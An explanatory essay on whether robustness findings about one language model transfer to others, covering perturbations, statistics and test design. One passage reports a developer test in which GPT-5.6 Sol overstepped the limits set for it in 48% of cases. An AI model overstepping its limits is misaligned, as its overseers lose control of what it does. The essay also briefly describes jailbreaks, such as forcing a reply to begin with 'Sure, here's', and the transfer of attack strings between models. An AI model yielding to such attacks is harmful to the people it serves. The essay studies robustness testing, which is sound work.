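# Do robustness findings about one language model hold for others? Testing transfer between models and across model generations

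## What a robustness finding is, and what it means for one to hold across models

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Robustness is the degree to which the model keeps behaving correctly when its input changes. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, write the model's output for an input x as f(x) and describe robustness as how stable or correct f(x) remains when a disturbance δ alters x. Their working definition covers typing mistakes, rewording, unfamiliar kinds of data and deliberate manipulation.

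A robustness finding is a measured claim about how a change in input affects the performance of particular models, for instance that spelling mistakes lower one model's accuracy on science questions by four percentage points. Most readers want to know about the model they are using or are about to buy, which the study probably did not include.

### Accidental changes and adversarial inputs

A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer. For example, the misspelled question "What is the captial of France?" still has the answer Paris. Other perturbations reword the question, or change only its layout by putting blank lines or quotation marks around the prompt. Some changes can alter the correct answer by accident, so this has to be checked. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark, used a second language model to check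 2,400 altered questions, and that model flagged five that had lost something essential. The problems were in words that carry the logic of a question, such as "greater than".

A tester measures the damage by running the same questions with and without the change and subtracting one accuracy from the other. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from the French company Mistral, answered 84% of a set of easy science questions correctly in their original wording. After a language model paraphrased the questions, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, or about 12% of its starting accuracy. Studies report drops both ways, and the two are easy to confuse.

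Adversarial inputs come from someone who wants the model to fail. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, in which an attacker tries to get the model to answer a request it should refuse. For example, if a model declines to help build a phishing website, the attacker might repeat the request and add an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's". The model should still refuse, so this too is a perturbation, but one the attacker chose for its effect.

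The usual measure here is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful. If a model complies with 20 harmful requests out of 100, the rate is 20%. The rate depends on who or what judges compliance, which may be a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or another language model. It also depends on how many tries the tester gives the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

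### Model-specific, and two meanings of "model-agnostic"

A finding is model-specific if it holds for the tested model but can't be assumed to hold for others. It is model-agnostic if it holds across a stated range of models, including some that nobody tested. Whether a finding is model-agnostic therefore depends on the range and on exactly what is claimed. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with French text in which a high rate of keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of all six models, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. "Typos lower accuracy on French text" is a reasonable candidate for a model-agnostic finding, at least for models like those six, but "typos lower accuracy by four points" is not, because the size of the drop varied so much. In *LANTERN* (2026), even the direction of the effect varied. On one set of reasoning problems, noisy input cut the accuracy of Microsoft's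 Phi-4 by 9.79% but slightly raised that of Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Authors sometimes generalise from very few models. The paraphrase study above tested two, Mistral's and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both lost between 6 and 10 points, and the paper concludes that the weakness is "a shared vulnerability". Because the models come from different developers, the result can't be a quirk of a single company's training. But both have about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and two models give hardly any idea of how far a third might differ.

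Researchers also call a method "model-agnostic" when it needs no access to a model's internals. Kumar and Mishra distinguish white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters or the raw scores it computes for possible next words, from black-box attacks, which only send inputs and read outputs. A black-box method will run on any model that accepts text, but that does not mean its results will be the same on each one. For example, a script that inserts typos can be used with any of these models, but the damage it does varies a good deal between them, as the figures above show.

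A finding can also be model-agnostic when the method behind it depends on a particular model's internals. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known white-box attack, uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. An attacker can then paste that string into a prompt for a different model. If it works there too, the attack has transferred from a source model to a target model. Attack transfer is narrower than the transfer of a finding, which means that what researchers found on one set of models also holds on another. A string made for one model may have no effect on a second, while a fresh search on the second succeeds just as often as the first search did. The finding about how often the search succeeds then transfers, even though the string does not. From here on, "model-agnostic" describes findings only.

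### What counts as the same model

A model family, such as Llama, Qwen or Anthropic's Claude, is a group of models from one developer that share a name and usually data, design or training methods. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. A successor is a later model in the same line. When a developer retires a model, it withdraws the model and requests to it fail. Anthropic's public retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*, gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for that snapshot and recommends claude-sonnet-5-5 in its place. Anthropic acknowledges there that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies".

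A product name identifies a model much less precisely than a snapshot does. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain several examples from 2026. On 28 May the company changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and in the interface for developers (the API), but kept the name. In January it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, and by mistake shortened the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. For more than three weeks, anyone who tested that model in ChatGPT on the Extended setting got less reasoning time than before. Also in January, OpenAI altered the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's own text. From March, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model as a fallback. OpenAI announced all of these changes,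 but readers of a study that gives only the product name and the year cannot know which version was tested.

One underlying model can also appear under two names. OpenAI says o3-pro used the same model as o3 but thought for longer. It could also search the web and run code. Such tools change how a system handles a garbled question, because it can look up what the user probably meant.

Developers who use the API can avoid part of the problem by requesting a dated snapshot. If they request an undated name, they get whichever snapshot it points to at the time. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when "gpt-4o" had started to point to the version of 6 August 2024, and received a list of which version each name pointed to. A robustness finding applies to the snapshot together with the prompt and configuration used in the test. Chouldechova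 and colleagues treat the response as a product of the prompt and the configuration, which includes the system prompt and the settings that control how the model selects words.

### Why models might share weaknesses, and why they might not

There are good reasons to expect some overlap. Developers train their models on much the same public text, and models trained on the same dataset can all learn the same bad shortcut. Kumar and Mishra give the example of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "no" and "never" predict contradiction so well in the training examples that models learn to rely on them. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, and *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reviews evidence that the new models inherit and amplify the older models' biases. Nearly all of these models use the same basic network design, the transformer, and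 go through similar rounds of training on human feedback.

The broadest evidence of overlap comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement on right answers would prove little, since any two good models agree on those. On a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for company and architecture.

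*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as capability increases, and its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to undo this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is inevitable because all forecasters tend to miss surprising events, but the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for humans.

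However, this evidence is indirect, because these studies compared errors on ordinary questions and did not alter the wording. Two models can miss the same chemistry question and still react quite differently to a missing letter in a prompt.

One reason to also expect differences between models is that they split text into tokens, short chunks of characters, before processing it. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model may split an altered question quite differently from the original even when a human reader barely notices the change. Model families split text in different ways, so the same typo may not affect them all in the same way.

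Size also affects robustness, but not always predictably. In the French experiment, the larger models lost less accuracy. But when Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with extra characters, three Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters lost 7.2, 16.5 and 5.4 points in the worst case, averaged over six benchmarks. Testing only the smallest and largest models would not have revealed the middle one's much larger loss.

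The leading commercial models differ as well. By the same measure, paraphrasing lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 5.7 points and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.4, while padding hurt Claude more. Part of that gap may come from settings, since Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little in their one direct test, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's loss from word-level noise from 2.79 to 2.38 points, though it remains a possible reason why some models are more robust than others.

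Safety training probably makes models differ most in how they respond to adversarial inputs, because each developer chooses what its models should refuse and how hard to train for it. Safety training can also change behaviour quickly. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task stays within the limits set for it. Without the safeguards that surround it in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped those limits in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, never did. The test is the developer's own and does not perturb inputs in the sense used here, but so large a change between the two models is a reason not to assume that a model resists attack about as well as the one before it.

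### How fast the models change

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It followed the last two with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* that the new pair has tighter safeguards around riskier cybersecurity requests, which also block some legitimate research. An attack success rate for such requests measured on GPT-6 Astra in October would therefore have needed measuring again within weeks.

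Anthropic released models at a similar pace. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.1 was still recent at that point, and TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* had grouped it with GPT-6 Astra as a new release.

Research papers do not keep up with the pace at which models are replaced. The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* is among the most recent papers, but it tested a GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025, which OpenAI has scheduled to shut down on 11 December 2026.

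Anyone who wants to rely on a robustness finding needs to know whether it holds for other current models and whether it will hold for future ones. A tester with access and a budget can largely answer the first question. Future models can't be tested yet, so the best available guide to the second is how often earlier findings about one model also held for its successor.

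## Deciding what is claimed and which models to test

Before testing whether a finding transfers, a tester has to write down what should carry over and to which models. Readers interpret "typos lower accuracy" as several different claims, and a result on a new model can support some of them and refute others.

### Five claims that can transfer

Suppose a study finds that typos lower the accuracy of models from three developers, A, B and C, by two, three and four percentage points respectively. The table lists five claims someone might apply to other models, roughly from weakest to strongest.

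| Claim | In the typo example | What would refute it on new models |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | Typos change accuracy | Accuracy barely differs with and without typos, in a test large enough to detect a difference that matters |
| Same direction | Typos lower accuracy | Typos raise accuracy, or leave it where it was |
| Similar size | Typos lower accuracy by two to four points | A drop of half a point, or of eight |
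| Same ranking | A's models lose least and C's lose most | C's next model loses clearly less than A's |
| Same cause | Typos do harm because they break words into unfamiliar tokens | Typos that break up a word do no more harm than typos that don't |

The ordering is only rough. A similar size implies the same direction, and the same direction implies an effect. But the ranking can stay the same even if every model's loss doubles, and two models can lose very different amounts from the same cause. It also matters whether a claim is about every model or the average. One model that loses no accuracy to typos refutes "typos lower every model's accuracy", while the average drop may be as large as before.

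A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect. On a test of 100 questions, a two-point drop is two questions, which chance can easily hide. The tester should decide in advance on the smallest drop that would matter, say one point, and use enough questions to rule out a drop of that size.

The GSM-Symbolic study took 100 school maths problems, made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants. (New numbers change the answer, so these are not strictly perturbations, but the claim has the same form as a claim about perturbations.) Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowing for some problems being harder than others. All 20 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Only 8 showed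 a statistically significant change, even before any correction for testing so many models at once. The evidence for a drop in every model was therefore much weaker than it had looked, although 100 original problems are too few to rule out a small drop in the other 12.

The direction of an effect needs checking in each model, because an average can hide opposite effects. *DEPART* (2026) analyzed seven models in 54 languages to see whether models do worse in languages that their tokenizers split into more pieces. The slopes differed in direction between models, and the pooled effect was near zero, which on its own could suggest that splitting made no difference in any model. Political scientists treat direction as a separate claim. According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), Egami and Hartman proposed separate estimators for "sign generalization" and "effect generalization".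 Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, developed a framework for accumulating evidence that is named after agreement in sign.

A claim about the size of an effect needs a range, which the tester must set before seeing the new results. In the French experiment described earlier, accuracy losses ran from under one point to about four. Those results support "typos lower accuracy by up to about four points" and refute "by three to four points", so a tester who chose the range afterwards could confirm or reject the claim at will. The tester should also state whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the model's starting accuracy.

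A ranking of models can carry over to new models only if something links them to the old ones, such as developer or size. One such claim is that larger models lose less, but the three Qwen models in *Brittlebench* are a counterexample for padded prompts, since the middle-sized one lost the most. Models with similar scores can also swap places by chance, so it is easy to read too much into a ranking. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared six models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro and found that the method of analysis could change which claims about the ranking were justified.

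The cause of a failure is the hardest finding to extend from one model to others. GSM-Symbolic had taken the drop in accuracy on its variants as a sign that language models in general don't really reason. Długosz and colleagues noticed that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, and allowing for this removed the significant drop in four of the eight affected models. They then gave the eight models differently worded examples to follow. Microsoft's phi-2 still did worse on the variants when it answered in words, but the difference disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer. Google's gemma-2b improved when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. Meta's Llama 3 8B often gave no answer in the new formats. Długosz and colleagues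 call these explanations hypotheses that still need to be confirmed by looking inside the models. Even so, the same symptom seems to have had several causes, and a remedy that works for one of these models could easily fail on another. Writing code helped phi-2, for example, but it would not help a model whose trouble is with the format.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. In it, people are equally good at some task, such as spelling, with nouns and with verbs. One researcher tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds that people do significantly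 better on the verbs.

Both differences would probably appear again if new people were tested on the same words, but both researchers are wrong about nouns and verbs in general. Words vary in difficulty just as people vary in ability, and each researcher happened to pick a list in which either the nouns or the verbs were easier. In their analyses, they accounted for chance in the selection of people but not of words. They treated the words as a fixed effect, as if no other words mattered, when they should have treated them as a random effect because the words were a sample from a larger population.

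In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that this mistake could raise the false positive rate of the usual tests to at least ten times the intended level in extreme cases. A test meant to have a 5% rate would then give false positives at least half the time. The same mistake occurs in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most brain researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet routinely compare equally small sets of pictures or sounds. *The generalizability crisis* (2020) extends the argument to the tasks and research sites that psychologists generalise over without treating them as samples.

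Ball and colleagues examined claims about what GPT-4 can do. They asked the model how many times "mango" appeared in lists of the words "mango" and "peach". On 500 ten-word lists it was right 89.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points by the textbook formula. Putting the list before the question raised accuracy to 96.6%. On 30-word lists, the same change raised it from 12.4% to 43.6%. Replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy on 20-word lists from 48.2% to 29.6%. The 2.7-point margin accounted only for random variation in the lists, so the claim "GPT-4 counts ten-item lists with 89% accuracy" was true of one wording and one pair of words.

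Whether one of their changes raised or lowered accuracy depended on the length of the list. When "mango" made up about 70% of the list instead of half, accuracy fell by 19 points on ten-word lists but rose by nearly 7 on 30-word lists. A tester who had tried only short lists would have confidently reported that the change was harmful.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds a similar error in studies that treat a single response as typical of a prompt, even though the model might have responded rather differently on the next try.

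The argument about words also applies to models. A researcher tests six models on thousands of questions, gets a small margin of error and concludes that typos lower the accuracy of "language models". The margin measures how much the result might change with other questions. It doesn't measure how much the result might change with a seventh model, however many questions the researcher adds.

Some researchers treat their models as a sample from a wider population. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on how well they keep track of where information came from, and includes a reanalysis that treats the six this way. The main results held up, and differences between models accounted for about 36% of the variation in one kind of error, though according to the paper six models give only a very imprecise estimate of that share. The reanalysis let the models differ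 in how often they made the error but assumed that the experimental change affected them all equally, which is the assumption a transfer test needs to check.

Treating the tested models as fixed is reasonable when the claim is only about them. A hospital choosing between three models for its help desk can test those three and ignore the rest. The fallacy is using the same results to make a claim about other models, as often happens in abstracts that refer simply to "AI".

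### Naming the target population

Researchers can avoid this by naming the target population, the set of models the claim is about, before choosing which models to test. Three populations cover most practical needs, and each requires a different sample.

Current frontier models, the most capable ones on offer, are few enough that a tester with a reasonable budget can test nearly all of them and hardly needs to extrapolate to untested models. But the population changes within weeks, so the claim needs a date, as in "the most capable model that each of five named developers offered on 1 December 2026".

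Open-weight models below a given size are a much larger population. Kim and colleagues mention one leaderboard with more than 2,000 models. Many models on such a list are adapted versions of the same few base models, so a random draw will include many closely related models. It is usually better to group the models by base model and then draw from the groups. The conclusion also has to state the size limit. The 20 models that Długosz and colleagues reran all had fewer than 30 billion parameters and came from the original study's list, and they say that their results may not hold for the most capable models.

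Researchers can't sample the next release in a model line, such as the one that will replace a company's current model. The only evidence comes from earlier releases in that line and how well findings carried over between them. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem one of external validity, because an effect measured under one training recipe may differ under another. A recipe here means everything that goes into making a model, including its design and training data. The paper discusses experiments that change the training, while a robustness test changes the input, but both kinds of result have to carry over to a model made differently.

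König and colleagues also consider experimenting on small, cheap models and extrapolating to large ones, which sometimes works very well. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions often fail when the training data or other parts of how a model is built change, and a new release usually changes several of these together. König and colleagues stress that tests on the small models can't show whether the extrapolation is valid, so researchers have to check it on larger ones. For a typo test, results from five small models can suggest what a frontier model will do, but researchers need to test at least a few frontier models before relying on that prediction.

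### Which models are close relatives

Testing five models that behave almost identically reveals little more than testing one. Kim and colleagues counted the wrong answers that models share, and their results show that the developer's name is a weak guide to which models are alike.

On the larger of the two leaderboards, sharing a developer raised the agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On the Stanford leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy (a typical difference between models) raised it by about 5.5. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company. In a third test, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, sharing a developer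 made no clear difference.

Kim and colleagues also found that two models with unrelated names, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. The companies had not publicly stated any connection between the models. A sample that included both would have looked more varied than it was.

If the weights are public, a tester can check for shared ancestry directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models started from separate random values. A layer in a neural network contains many small computing units, which can be consistently reordered without changing the output. If one model derives from the other, unit 17 in one will usually best match unit 17 in the other, whereas if they started separately, the best match could be anywhere in the layer.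 The test pairs up the most similar units, measures how closely their order agrees, and calculates how likely that agreement would be by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test worked even for Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, and it confirmed that a leaked model called Miqu-70B derived from Llama 2. A variant of the test also works on models of different designs and can trace individual layers. It showed which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

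These tests need the models' weights, so outsiders can't run them on most frontier models. They also treat two models as independent if the models started from separate random values, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers. If a test finds that two models are not independent, that is a good reason to drop one from the sample, or at least to count the two as one. But two models that the test treats as independent may still react to typos in the same way.

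### The effective number of models

There is a simple way to express how much correlation reduces the value of a sample. Suppose each of n models gives a result with variance v, and the results of every pair of models have correlation r. The variance of their average is then (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m unrelated results would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of models:

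n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, the effective number is n, and if r is 1, it is 1 however many models there are. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, asked five small models whether each of about 65,000 Linux software packages had anything to do with cryptography, and counted the "yes" votes for each package. If the models had voted independently, the variance of that count would have been 0.378. It was actually 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, which corresponds to an r of about 0.52. The five models therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.52) = 5 / 3.08, or about 1.6 independent models. Ten models with the same correlation would count as about 1.8, and adding more would never bring the total to 2.

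Part of that correlation is harmless, though, because models that correctly recognise a package as involving cryptography will all vote "yes". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, excludes this kind of agreement by looking only at errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, compared with about 2.0 for five of them.

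The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, but the correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore also divided the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't require this assumption, and got almost the same figure. Kohli gives a confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31 and says that it applies only to these nine models. But a caption in the same paper says that no panel of current models could exceed about 2.6, which is another instance of the fixed-effect fallacy.

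Choosing models from different families helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open-weight models from five families in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. With one of their two methods of reading a verdict from a model's internals, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Using these correlations in the formula, five models from the same family have an effective number of about 2.0, compared with 2.5 for five models from different families. Asking the same model again does not replace adding another model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

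All these figures come from answers to ordinary questions, and it would be a mistake to use them directly in a robustness test, which depends on the correlation between the perturbation's effects on each model. For example, two models might answer 100 questions and both miss the same 30 hard ones. With typos added, each misses five more, but not the same five. Their errors on the misspelled questions now have a correlation of 0.78, so the two models appear to provide little more evidence than one. But the typos caused new errors on different questions, so the correlation between the effects is slightly below zero. Conversely, two models might share few ordinary mistakes but fail on the same misspelled words because they use the same tokenizer.

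To find out whether two models fail on the same altered questions, the tester records for each question whether the typo changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and correlates those changes between the models. If the claim is about average losses, the tester also needs to know whether models from the same family have similar losses. Suppose three models from one family all lose about six points while three from another all lose about two. The tester would then learn very little from a fourth model in either family, but a lot from a model in a third family. In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, the Qwen models' losses from padding differed so much that one was a poor guide to the others, and a second or third was well worth testing.

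A tester can't know this correlation before collecting data, so it makes sense to plan as if it were substantial, measure it in a small pilot and then decide where to spend the rest of the budget. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as descriptive and not generalise beyond the models they tested. Five versions of Llama would not meet this minimum because they are not independent of one another.

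### Choosing the sample

If the claim is about current models in general, it is usually best to test one model from each of as many developers as possible before adding a second from any of them. Models from different developers are likely to differ in data, design and safety training, which makes the sample broad but also means that a difference between two developers' models can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

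Size is easier to isolate because many open-weight families come in several sizes with similar training. Testing three sizes from one family gives some idea of whether size matters. The Qwen results show why these should include a middle size. If the budget allows, the test is worth repeating in a second family, because a pattern found in one family may be peculiar to it.

Comparing models by release date needs more care. König and colleagues describe calendar time as a confounder, meaning that it changes along with the factor of interest and can be mistaken for it. Newer models differ from older ones in design, but developers have also increasingly tuned the training data towards benchmark tasks. If typos harm a 2026 model's performance less than a 2024 model's, the reason could be a better design, more misspelled text in training, or test questions in the training data. Including an older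 model from two or three of the same lines shows whether robustness has changed over time within each line, but not why.

Reasoning settings are the easiest thing to vary, because the tester can run the same snapshot with little reasoning and with a lot. This tests the effect of reasoning directly, since nothing else about the model changes. But both runs still count as one model, so a study of four models at three reasoning levels has twelve sets of results but at most four models to generalise from.

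With a budget for nine models, a tester might take the main current model from each of five developers, two more sizes from one of those families, and the previous version of one of the other four. Two of these eight could run at both a low and a high reasoning setting. The ninth would be the newest release available, and the tester would not test it until the end. Someone who only cares about the next release of one line should instead test as many past versions of that line as are still available, with two or three models from other developers for comparison.

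The newest model is worth holding out because it is the closest available substitute for a future one. Before running it, the tester uses the results from the other eight models to write down a prediction, for instance that typos will lower its accuracy by one to four points. A rise in accuracy would then refute the claim about direction, if that claim was about every model, and a drop of seven points would refute the claim about size. A drop of two points would be encouraging but weak evidence, because a claim that is wrong for a third of all models would still pass a test on one model two times out of three.

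The tester has to choose the held-out model before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to pick one that fits. The tester can also use that model only once. If the prediction fails and the tester widens the range to fit the new result, the model becomes part of the evidence for the revised claim, and testing the revision means waiting for the next release. Developers now release models so often that the wait may be only weeks.

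## Making measurements on different models comparable

The simplest safeguard is to compare each model with itself. Its clean and perturbed runs should use the same questions, snapshot, settings and grading, so that only the perturbation differs. Comparing accuracy drops between models is harder, because their clean accuracies differ and they don't all support the same settings.

### Choosing a scale before seeing the results

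Suppose typos lower model A's accuracy from 60% to 50% and model B's from 95% to 90%. A loses 10 percentage points and B only 5, so A looks more fragile. But B's errors double, from 5 in every 100 questions to 10, while A's rise by a quarter, from 40 to 50.

Statisticians often use a third scale, the log-odds. If p is the accuracy, the odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The falls are:

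A: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.405 − 0 = 0.41

B: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.944 − 2.197 = 0.75

On this scale, too, B is the more fragile model.

The same thing happens with real models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in a tenth of the words in four benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 47.6% for Mistral-7B and from 90.8% to 81.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Mistral-7B lost more points (11.2 against 9.3), but its errors rose by only about a quarter, while GPT-5.4's doubled. The log-odds of a correct answer fell by 0.45 for Mistral-7B and 0.81 for GPT-5.4.

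The best scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a company that pays for each additional wrong answer. The ratio of errors matters more to a team that has just enough staff to correct the current number of mistakes. Log-odds are useful for comparing a perturbation's effect on models with different starting accuracies, since a fall of 0.5 takes a model from 60% to about 48% but from 95% only to 92%. That comparison assumes that typos make questions harder by a similar amount whatever the starting accuracy, which may not be true. A tester who picks the scale after seeing the results can present either model as more fragile, so the plan should specify the scale. Publishing each model's accuracy with and without typos lets readers convert to another scale.

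### Floors and ceilings

Changing the scale doesn't help if the test is too hard or too easy. PIQA, one of the four benchmarks, asks about everyday physical tasks and offers two answers, so a model that guesses gets about 50%. Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models on PIQA, varying the share of words that had typos.

| Model | Accuracy without typos | Loss with typos in 5% of words | Loss with typos in 30% of words | Accuracy at 30% |
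|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.2% | 8.7 points | 39.8 points | 49.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.3% | 10.7 points | 33.9 points | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 10.5 points | 25.3 points | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% | 5.5 points | 23.9 points | 45.4% |

With typos in 30% of words, every model was close to guessing, and the higher a model's starting accuracy, the more it lost. Qwen lost the most because it started highest, but with typos in only 5% of words, it lost less than Gemma or Llama. A floor effect is easy to spot because the clean accuracies are spread out while the perturbed ones cluster near the guessing level. The remedy is a milder perturbation or questions with more possible answers.

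Very easy questions can hide fragility through a ceiling effect. Typos can make a model much less sure of its answers without making any of them wrong, so accuracy stays near 100% with and without typos, and the model looks robust. Harder questions help, as long as the model can still answer enough of them correctly without typos. Zhu and colleagues used algebra problems on which a larger Llama model scored 68% without typos, and they warn that competition problems can be so hard that accuracy is near the floor even before typos are added.

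### Reasoning effort, temperature and output limits

A setting can change how much accuracy a model loses to typos while barely changing its accuracy on clean text. Without typos, GPT-5.4 scored 90.8% with reasoning off and 90.5% with reasoning set to high. Keyboard typos lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. Zhu and colleagues used only 100 questions per benchmark for this comparison, so part of the gap may be chance, and in *Brittlebench* reasoning slightly reduced the drop for a Claude model. Still, a tester who runs one model with reasoning and another without could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a difference between the models, and checking the clean scores would not reveal the error.

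Giving every model the same effort label doesn't solve this. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests models on tasks in a video game, ran GPT-6 Astra at "high", Kimi K3 at "max" and a Qwen model at "xhigh", and nobody knows how these labels compare across developers. In *Reveree* (2026), a test of how well AI agents work out what a compiled program does, raising the effort from low to extra-high lowered Claude Opus's score from 0.517 to 0.448, while GPT-5 scored better at its highest setting than at its default (0.436 against 0.364). Running each model at its default, lowest and highest settings, and checking whether the conclusion about robustness still holds, is usually more informative.

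Researchers often can't set the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, for every model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered no temperature control when *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them alongside two models that did. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1.0, Kimi K2.5's documentation lists a fixed value, and the service that passed on the requests did not report which value applied. Researchers who report "temperature 0.5 for all models" may therefore be wrong without knowing it.

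How much temperature matters depends on the task. In *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, switching between temperature 0 and the developer's recommended value made no significant difference for any of eleven models. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on short sets of competition maths problems varied by up to 15 points with temperature. A small pilot at two temperatures, on the models that allow it, shows whether temperature matters for the task at hand.

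Giving every model the same limit on output length can heavily favour one of them. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models at the same limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school maths problems with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.4% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B came first with 94.9%. On graduate-level science questions, even the largest limit cut off 59.7% of the answers from Qwen-3 32B, which writes out long reasoning, but only 0.5% of those from Llama 3.3 70B.

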